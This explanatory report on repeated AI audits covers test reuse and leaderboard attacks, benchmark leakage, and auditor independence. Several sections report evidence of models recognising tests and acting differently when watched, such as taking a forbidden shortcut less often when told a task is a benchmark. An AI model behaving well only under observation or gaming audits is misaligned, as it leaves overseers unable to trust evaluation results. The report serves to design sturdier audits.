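A developer whose own tests are accurate rarely triggers a disagreement and so learns almost nothing about the hidden cases. The noise also hides how any single case affected the answer. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of safe checks can grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases, as long as disagreements stay rare.

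They demonstrated the problem on data that contained nothing to find. Each of 10,000 hidden records had 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen as if by coin toss, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst picked 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label in both the open and the hidden records, and combined them. Measured on the ordinary hidden set, the combination appeared to be over 63% accurate. With the reusable holdout, the same procedure gave an estimate within the four-point allowance. The experiment used less strict settings than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover this result, but it suggests that the method works in practice.

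This method suits audits where the auditor's job is to confirm scores the developer already publishes. It's less useful to a developer who needs to know which cases went wrong.

### The ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in which teams submit many entries and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The organizer chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and keeps a record of the lowest error rate so far. The organizer measures each new entry's error on the hidden cases. If the error is lower than the record by more than the margin, the organizer publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin, as the new record. Otherwise the organizer publishes the old record again.

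Suppose the record error is 12%. An entry with an error of 11.6% gets the answer "12%", because the improvement is too small. An entry with 10.7% gets "11%", which is the new record. A later entry with 10.4% also gets "11%". The team can't tell whether a small change helped, so it can't build up an advantage from many small chance improvements.

Blum and Hardt also showed how to exploit an ordinary leaderboard. An attacker submits random answers, keeps the entries that happen to score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden yes-or-no questions and 1,000 random entries, the combined entry would score about 61% without any ability to do the task. With ten rounds and 4,600 cases, the same attack would gain only about one percentage point. An auditor who meets the developer ten times therefore faces much less risk from this attack than one who gives the developer an automated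 scoring service.

On a real competition with 1,785 scored entries, the ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so the restriction did little harm. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the ladder needs more hidden cases when a participant holds more accounts. A company could get the advantage of extra accounts by submitting near-identical products for separate audits. The ladder also publishes the best score so far, so the score doesn't fall when a repair makes the model worse. An auditor who uses the ladder has to check that the company sells the version that earned the score.

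### A simulated attack on a sealed audit

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) simulates an attacker who tries to improve a model's audit score without improving the model. The model predicts the colours in grid puzzles. The attacker never sees the 200 hidden cases but can request 8,000 scores and use each one to choose the next change.

Mittal and Gupta measured how much more the model seemed to improve on the hidden cases than on new ones. They counted the attack as successful if this gap exceeded 1.64 on their scale, the most that sampling error should explain. They ran the attack 20 times for each way of releasing scores.

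| What the attacker receives | Average gap | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score on the same cases every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| A score on a fresh subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| A score released by the ladder rule | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh subsamples kept the attacker below the threshold, but the remaining gap was still most of what the threshold allowed, so "0 of 20" makes that defence look stronger than it was. Rounding worked perfectly here, perhaps because the attack depended on small changes in the score. An attacker who made larger changes might gain more from rounded scores.

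The attacker also had 40 requests for every hidden case, far more than a developer gets in an audit with ten rounds. Even when the auditor released exact scores, the attack failed in every run with 3,200 or more hidden cases. The simulation is good evidence that an automated scoring service with a small test set is dangerous, but we can't conclude much from it about a slow audit with a large test set.

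### Benchmarks that held up

A benchmark is a public test that many developers use to compare their systems. After almost a decade of reuse, scores on the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 should in theory have been badly inflated. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked this by building new test sets with the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. If later models had been tuned to the old test, they should have gained less on the new one. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

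In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) attributed the result to similarity among the models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When one model scores well by luck, a similar model tends to get lucky on the same images, so testing both adds little risk of a misleading score beyond testing one. They calculated that, because of this similarity, the benchmark could be used to test about four times as many models as the standard formula allows.

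There are other explanations, and several may be true at once. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who ignore results that don't clearly beat the record are following the ladder rule without knowing it. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that a test is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while a hiring model that only accepts or rejects has two.

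Evidence from competitions on the website Kaggle is mixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that scores on the reused test sets were often significantly inflated. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a larger 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues that found little evidence of such inflation. The larger study deserves more weight because the earlier claim rested on examples from particular competitions.

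These findings are reassuring about reusing a large test set to measure overall accuracy, especially since successive repaired versions of one model are probably even more alike than 66 separate models. They are less reassuring about retesting specific problems the auditor has found, because a repair changes the model's behaviour on exactly those kinds of cases.

### Benchmarks that leaked

Language models can also learn a test directly, because their training text may include its questions and answers. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a comparison in which some models scored up to 8% worse on a newly written version of a school mathematics benchmark than on the original.

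*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found a more extreme case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. After answering one question from the programming benchmark HumanEval, the model went on to write out the next four problems and their official solutions, including a spelling mistake in the original. It reproduced 96% of the benchmark this way. The researchers then gave the model no credit for any test item it had reproduced. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. That penalty is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items without seeing them first, but two of the other models lost less than two points.

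The same researchers tested whether models could reproduce grading rules that nobody had given them. One task was to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although none were in the instructions. While solving tasks normally, it reproduced apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. These numbers are approximate because an AI judge counted the cases.

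Readers of an audit report need to see the faults from the first round, but any test case in the report can end up in the next model's training data. Auditors can publish each fault, its failure rate and a few examples, and keep the remaining cases secret until they retire the test.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Signs of this recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. Recognition is harmless unless it changes the model's behavior, in which case a test can be as misleading as Volkswagen's laboratory results, however many cases the auditor uses.

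*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading models, when asked, could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use at well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones by reading a model's internal activity. It scored above 0.7 in all six models studied, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but that difference could be stylistic.

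Models seem to be getting better at recognizing tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this ability grows with model size. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes this finding to Neo Research and says the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

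Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a substantive choice, in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little about how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The direction matters because a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

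*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If an auditor's prompts were as obvious as that line, the audit would find about a fifth of the cheating that happened without the line. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it notice on its own. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study that points to smaller effects. Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements such as "this is a test" in the reasoning of openly available models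 and found at most small changes in their answers.

Still, auditors can't assume the effect is small for the model they are auditing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### How repairs could teach recognition

Training on audit findings could make evaluation awareness worse. An auditor's cases usually share features besides the fault, such as invented names, a tidy format or an unusually blunt request. If the developer trains the model to behave safely on those cases, the model can learn to avoid the fault in general or to be careful only when a prompt looks like the auditor's work. Training rewards both equally, and a model that has learned either one passes the retest if the auditor writes the next round in the same style.

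There is little evidence for this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 finding by Deckenbach and colleagues that knowledge about evaluations, acquired in training, may make models act more safely even when they don't mention being tested. That supports one step of the argument, but it doesn't show that ordinary repairs after an audit teach a model enough to have this effect.

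According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. After several rounds of training on similar tests, a better score could partly reflect the model's improved ability to recognize tests. To check, an auditor can rewrite some cases to look like ordinary use and compare the results with those on the originals. A model that is safe only on obvious tests will do worse on the rewritten ones.

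### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy below hides information from the developer or delays it, which also hinders a developer who wants to fix the problem.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost to the developer | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved tests | Tuning to the reported cases | Learns that a repair failed but not why | The tests wear out, and the model may recognise them |
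| Rotating test writers | Tuning to one auditor's style | Explains the system to each new team, and can't easily compare rounds | Different writers may use the same templates |
| Describing the class of fault and withholding the cases | Training on the exact cases | Has to write its own cases and may misread the description | The developer can guess likely tests |
| Monitoring after release | Relying on tests that differ from real use | Pays for continuous review and may discover faults in public | Users meet the fault before the developer does |

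Reserved tests are the easiest to add, since the auditor only has to keep some cases back. But small reserves give imprecise estimates. In the earlier example, the hiring auditor gave the developer 50 of the 140 rejected CVs and kept 90. Even if the auditor chose the 50 at random, it can use the remaining 90 to guarantee its estimate of the failure rate on such CVs only to within 14 percentage points in one test, and to within 24 points after ten pass/fail rounds. To reserve enough cases, an auditor has to generate many more than it needs to demonstrate the fault.

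Keeping test cases secret also makes mistakes in them harder to catch. If the auditor has labelled a case wrongly, the developer could waste weeks trying to satisfy it. One solution is to let someone who works for neither side inspect disputed cases. Another, which Renggli and colleagues recommend, is for the auditor to give the developer the whole set when retiring it. The developer can then use the old cases for its own work and report any mistakes, although it gets the details a round or more late.

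Rotating test writers is probably the best defence against a model that has learned one auditor's habits. But a worse score in the next round may mean only that the new writers chose harder cases, as happened with the new ImageNet images. The auditor can check whether the model got worse or the cases got harder by running the old version of the model on the new cases, which adds to the cost of each round.

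Withholding the cases works best when the auditor can describe the fault precisely. If the auditor reports that the model rejects qualified applicants who have a career break of any length, the developer knows what to repair and has a reason to cover long and repeated breaks too. A developer told only that the model is sometimes manipulative will need examples. A reasonable compromise is to provide a few examples of each kind of failure and reserve the rest, including some kinds of variant that the examples don't cover.

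Monitoring avoids the problem of recognition because the cases come from real use. Reviewing a random sample of 4,600 logged decisions would measure the hiring model's failure rate to within two points and take about 380 expert hours. But the reviewers have to be able to tell whether each decision was right, and the employer may never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. Monitoring also comes too late to replace testing before release for faults that could cause serious harm. It can still show whether a repair that passed the retest works in real use, if the auditor rather than the developer draws the sample.

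## Threats to an auditor's independence

An auditor's judgement can weaken over several rounds, even if the test cases stay hidden. IESBA, the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, requires auditors to have both independence of mind, meaning that nothing improper influences their judgement, and independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would trust that judgement.

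An auditor can be independent without appearing so, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who owns shares in a developer may still judge its model fairly, but readers of the audit have no way to know that. Someone with no financial ties may have grown fond of the developer's staff and started to excuse their mistakes. Rules mostly deal with appearance because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind. Critics of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have raised this kind of concern about its ties to AI companies.

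### The five threats

The accountants' code names five threats to independence. Some of them grow with every round.

| Threat | Meaning | One-off certifier | Auditor in its fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the judgement | Wants the developer's next product too | Wants a sixth round |
| Self-review | The auditor relies on its own or its firm's earlier work without judging it properly | Arises if the firm also advised on the system | Judges repairs it suggested, and parts it cleared in earlier rounds |
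| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position until it loses objectivity | Advertises its certificate as proof that the product is safe | Has defended the developer's progress to a regulator |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic or too trusting | Usually small after a short visit | Accepts explanations that it would have checked in the first round |
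| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure stops the auditor from acting objectively | The developer threatens to sue over a fail | The developer threatens to cut off access before the work is finished |

A certifier's independence advantage over a repeat auditor is largest if it never works with the developer again. A certifier that renews a certificate every three years and visits in between gradually becomes familiar with the developer, as a repeat auditor does.

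Self-review can arise even when the auditor gives no advice. Suppose the auditor of a hiring model finds in round five that the model penalizes part-time work. A check of an old version reveals the same fault in round two, when the auditor reported no problem with work patterns. To report the fault fully, the auditor has to admit missing it three times, an embarrassment that a new auditor would not face.

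### Naming a fault and designing the repair

The usual worry about self-review in a repeated audit is that the auditor will help to design a repair and then pass it. How serious this is depends on what the auditor contributed. In the hiring example, it could do any of the following:

- **Report a disparity.** The auditor writes that the model rejected 140 of 200 accepted CVs after the auditor added a career break. The developer decides what to do. If the repair fails, the auditor has nothing to defend.
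- **Recommend a method.** The auditor advises the developer to retrain the model on data in which career breaks have no connection with hiring. If the new model still rejects these applicants, either the developer did the work badly or the advice was wrong. The auditor now has a reason to prefer the first explanation, or to see a partial improvement as a success.
- **Write the filter.** The auditor writes the code that sends rejected CVs with career breaks to a human recruiter. In the retest it is marking its own work, and it will probably test the cases it had in mind when it wrote the code.

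An auditor goes from naming a fault to designing the fix when it chooses between possible repairs. The boundary is blurry because a precise diagnosis can leave only one obvious repair. If the auditor reports that a model subtracts points for every month out of work, the developer will naturally remove the subtraction. The auditor then has some stake in its diagnosis being correct, though much less than if it had written the new code.

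An auditor can still specify the result it wants from a repair, such as no more than 10 rejections in 200 new CVs, without telling the developer how to achieve it.

### Does all useful feedback compromise the auditor?

Ryan Carrier objected to the pymetrics audit on the grounds that an audit should have no feedback loop to the company. The argument behind his objection applies to every repeated audit. Feedback is useful only if it changes the system, and the auditor then judges a system it helped shape. A bad result reflects badly on the auditor, so the auditor will want a good result.

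The weak step in the argument is the claim that a bad result reflects badly on the auditor. A failed repair does reflect badly on an auditor who recommended the method, but mostly not on one who only reported the fault, because the original finding still stands and the auditor may even look more perceptive. The argument is therefore a good reason for auditors to limit their advice, but it does not show that they should withhold their findings.

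Some auditors will need to give advice anyway, because a small developer may not know how to repair a model. One solution is to have separate people advise the developer. They should come from a different firm, because the code's definition of self-review includes work by anyone else in the auditor's firm. aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour* sets out this definition for accountancy students. Auditors who share profits with the advisers also have an interest in the advice turning out well.

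A second auditor can do the retest instead. This removes most of the self-review threat and the reluctance to admit earlier mistakes. But the second auditor has to learn the system from the beginning, which costs money and may cause it to miss faults the first would have found. The first auditor can reduce that cost by handing over its reserved test cases, as long as the second also writes some of its own.

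Disclosure is cheaper than hiring a second auditor. The report lists every recommendation the auditor made and which of them the developer followed, so readers can discount the results when the auditor retests fixes it recommended. But readers may not know how much to discount. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the experimenters disclosed their incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure works better alongside a second auditor than as a substitute for one.

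### Tenure, rotation and consulting in financial auditing

Researchers have studied whether financial auditors do worse work when they return to the same clients for years. The results are less alarming than the list of threats suggests, because new auditors seem to make more mistakes than those who have been with a client for years.

Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared companies whose auditors had served for two or three years, four to eight years, and nine years or more. They judged the accounts by accruals, the estimates of income and costs that managers can most easily manipulate. Compared with accounts under auditors in the middle group, accounts were less reliable under the newest auditors and no worse under the longest-serving. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*,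 compared companies that the US securities regulator had cited for fraud with companies it had not. Fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years, and they found no sign that it was more likely after a long tenure.

Comparisons of new and long-serving auditors can mislead because companies usually choose when to change auditors. A company with something to hide may replace an auditor who asks difficult questions. New auditors would then have worse clients, and would look worse even if they were equally good.

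Italy offers a better test because its law forces listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) excluded voluntary changes and still found lower-quality accounts in a new auditor's first three years than in later years. New firms worked more hours in the first year but charged 16% less than normal, and they raised their fees afterwards. Outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their last year.

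Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) found that audit quality fell when tenure became very long, but only for privately held clients. They measured quality by the grades that one of the four largest accounting firms gave its own audits, which is a more direct measure than accruals. First-year audits got lower grades, but quality soon improved. For companies registered with the US securities regulator, audits were most likely to get a high grade after a very long tenure, perhaps because those auditors face more outside scrutiny.

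Replacing the partner in charge of the audit while keeping the same firm may avoid some of the cost of changing firms. China requires this, and Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in the outgoing partner's last year and the incoming partner's first. The outgoing partner knows that somebody will soon check the work, and the incoming partner looks at the accounts afresh.

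The evidence on consulting is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined about 3,000 US companies and found more signs of manipulated earnings where the auditor earned a larger share of its fees from other services. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted better for companies' performance and found no systematic evidence that consulting had compromised the auditors. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between these corrections and paying the auditor to design financial information systems, the closest equivalent to writing the filter. They also found that companies that bought more tax services from their auditor made fewer corrections.

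Bans on consulting therefore rest more on appearance than on proven harm. I am still wary of applying these results to AI auditors who write fixes, because financial auditors work under detailed standards, inspections and the threat of lawsuits, and AI auditors mostly don't. The findings on new auditors probably transfer better, since an AI system can take at least as long to understand as a set of accounts.

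### Bank examiners who work at one bank

Government examiners work in the offices of large US banks, sometimes for years. An AI auditor who works closely with one developer is in a similar position. The main concern is regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the interests of the industry they oversee.

David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, later told the Senate Banking Committee that the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked him in 2009 to study systemic risk after the financial crisis. Beim's review, based largely on interviews with the New York Fed's staff, described supervisors who deferred to the banks, relied on them for information and hesitated to disagree with colleagues. One employee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. These are first-hand accounts, but people who have just lived through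 a crisis may remember the warning signs as clearer than they seemed at the time, and the review had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere.

*Inconsistent Regulators* has a stronger design because federal and state regulators take turns supervising the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so neither can choose the easier banks. Federal regulators downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state regulators did, and banks reported more bad loans while under federal supervision. A bank's rating therefore depends partly on who examines it, even when the rating scale is the same. But federal and state regulators differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show that state regulators were more lenient because they were closer to the banks.

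Closeness also has benefits. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises research finding that examiners' ratings contain information missing from public data, and that on-site examinations and proximity to the bank make the ratings more informative. Moving examiners away might make them more independent but less well informed.

Regulators have tried several compromises. According to the GAO (2019), the audit agency of the US Congress, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) moves the lead examiners of large banks to a different bank every five years and has other staff review findings before they become final. The GAO also found that OCC teams did not have to document the internal discussions, or the conversations with banks, that led to important decisions. Without those records, a reviewer can't tell whether a finding was dropped because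 the evidence was weak or because the bank complained. An auditor of AI systems could keep such records with little effort.

The GAO recommended that another regulator, the FDIC, rotate the case managers of large banks. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that FDIC examiners had described biased behaviour, including potentially inappropriate informal meetings. The case managers were not always on site, so working from another building does not by itself prevent close ties.

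American Banker reported that an outside review for the OCC recommended moving resident examiners into shared offices, partly so that they could compare banks. According to Zacks, the OCC later halted the move because of the cost of office space and the burden of travel, and pointed to its rotation of examiners as a safeguard.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies many of these safeguards to technology companies. It governs online platforms of every size but requires yearly audits only of platforms and search engines on an official list, which reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Services added in 2024 published their first audits in 2025, so ChatGPT's first audit will probably appear in 2027.

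Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. For each audit:

1. The company gives the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answers its questions.
2. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".
3. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable.
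4. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the company adopts an audit implementation report, which sets out what it will do in response. If it rejects a recommendation, it has to explain why and describe any alternative measures.

The auditor must not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can't audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result.

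These rules prohibit auditors from consulting but require them to give advice. An auditor who recommends a specific measure one year may have to judge it the next, like someone who recommends a method in the hiring example. The law could reduce this threat by having auditors state the result the company must achieve and letting the company choose the measures.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the audited platforms itself, so it has an interest in the system looking effective.

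| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The drop in negative opinions from 11% to 6% may partly reflect better compliance, but it could also come from a change in the mix of services, since four were new in 2025. The percentages for the three kinds of opinion also add up to 100%, so they leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. If auditors give no opinion on the duties with the worst problems, the overall results look better.

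Auditors stayed silent in some of these cases. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes guidance from an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors to withhold judgement in many cases where the Commission is already investigating the same duty. Its stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

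In the first round, FTI Consulting ignored this guidance when it audited X. It gave the only negative opinions in that round on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next round. BDO gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. KPMG found that X received no negative opinions on individual duties that year, though the overall opinion on X was negative because of the number of investigations.

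Rotating auditors is normally considered a safeguard, but a company that can choose when to rotate can use it to replace a critical auditor. Albert found that only two of the 19 services in both rounds, X and AliExpress, changed auditors. X may have had other reasons for the change.

Returning auditors do not always become lenient. Wikipedia kept its auditor, yet went from no negative opinions in 2024 to the highest percentage of negative opinions of any service in 2025. That percentage is somewhat exaggerated, because the auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG counted it for every duty in that article. FTI also stayed critical of Pornhub. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round, which is still incomplete, FTI found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.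 Despite the repeated finding, Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

Even a tough auditor needs something to measure against, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some first-round reports used benchmarks that the platforms had defined. Albert found that auditors of systemic risks mostly checked whether companies had the right procedures and documents. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined audits of duties concerning algorithms, wrote that little is known about how effective the audits are. EPD's *The Digital Services Act* found no meaningful change between the first two sets of the platforms' own risk reports in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate.

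### Auditors who use the auditee's own model

An auditor can satisfy every rule about money and relationships and still share the auditee's blind spots. Suppose the auditor of a hiring model uses a chatbot to decide which rejected applicants were qualified, and the chatbot and the hiring model share an underlying model. If that underlying model treats career breaks as a sign of poor commitment, the chatbot will tend to label applicants rejected for career breaks as unqualified.

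*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how many AI components it shares with the auditee, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor would therefore get a 0 if it used the auditee's model and relied on the system's account of itself.

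One way to estimate how much shared components matter is borrowed from engineering. Engineers divide a backup part's failures into those whose cause also disables the main part and those that happen separately. Here, the auditor's AI is the backup. Suppose the audited system has missed 100 faults, and each system misses 10% of faults overall.

| | Outside firm using the auditee's model family | In-house team using different models and fixed-rule checks |
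|---|---|---|
| Faults both miss for a shared reason | 90 | 5 |
| Faults the auditor's AI catches | 9.9 | 85.9 |
| Share of caught faults that the auditor reports | 90% | 60% |
| Faults reported | 8.9 | 51.6 |

The in-house team reports almost six times as many faults as the outside firm, even though it is more likely to withhold what it finds. Hiring more auditors with the same model family hardly helps the outside firm, because they all miss the same 90 faults.

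This calculation supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Its numbers come from assumptions, as Ghanem and Al-Bander say plainly, and nobody measured the 90 shared misses or the 60% reporting rate. If the fixed-rule checks don't help with the hardest kinds of fault, the in-house figure falls to 30.6. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and anything that human auditors find for themselves, which could be a lot in a good audit.

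Some measurements suggest that different models share mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges. The standard formula for the number of independent opinions is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Nine judges count as two when ρ is about 0.44. Changing vendors therefore helps, but less than the number of vendors suggests.

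Auditors can avoid the problem for some checks by not using a model. A short program can calculate the selection-rate ratio, and people can judge a random sample of the CVs that the chatbot labelled. For other checks, the auditor needs to know which model the developer used, and developers don't always say. When they don't, Ghanem and Al-Bander would limit the audit to a grade of 1, on the principle that an auditor can't claim independence from a model it can't identify.

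## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to avoid reporting bad news, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. The strength of this incentive depends on what the auditor would lose by reporting a fault and what it would risk by hiding one.

### When a false pass pays

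Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to leave it out of the report. Leaving it out protects future fees from the client, but somebody may expose the omission later, which could cost the auditor its reputation, its licence or a lawsuit. For an auditor who cares only about money, a false pass pays when:

fee × further audits × chance of losing them after a bad report > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

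As a hypothetical example, suppose the fee is $100,000 per audit, the auditor expects nine more audits, and an unfavorable report brings a 50% chance of losing them all. A false pass has a 2% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $10 million.

future fees protected: $100,000 × 9 × 0.5 = $450,000

expected cost of exposure: 0.02 × $10,000,000 = $200,000

The auditor gains $250,000 on average by hiding the fault. It would earn more by reporting the fault if the chance of exposure were above 4.5%, or if it expected fewer than four further audits. A bigger penalty could also make reporting more profitable, but it would have to exceed $22.5 million, and a firm worth $5 million can't lose more than $5 million.

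Now suppose a regulator picks the auditor at random for a single audit and guarantees the fee. A false pass would then protect no future fees from this client, but it would still cost the auditor an expected $200,000. The company could offer a bribe, but it would have to pay more than $200,000 and keep the payment secret.

A one-off certifier that the company chooses is in a different position because it depends on what clients in general think of it, even if it never sees the same client again. Suppose it certifies 300 products a year at $20,000 each, and failing one product would give it a reputation for strictness that sends 5% of its customers to a rival for a year. Failing that product would cost it 15 × $20,000 = $300,000, again more than $200,000.

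The calculation leaves out conscience and self-deception. Many auditors would report the fault even if doing so lost them money. But an auditor whose income depends on a client may sincerely come to believe that a fault is minor, and the threat of exposure does little to correct a bias the auditor hasn't noticed.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and sends a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

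Under the old system's rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

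The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements backchecks.
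- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges did backchecks at some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

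| Result in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: auditors' share of readings within the limit, minus the backcheckers' share | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but backchecks showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported readings just below the limit for some very clean plants, probably because making up readings cost less than testing.

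The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better firms can't explain the whole improvement. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the backcheckers did.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. However, they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

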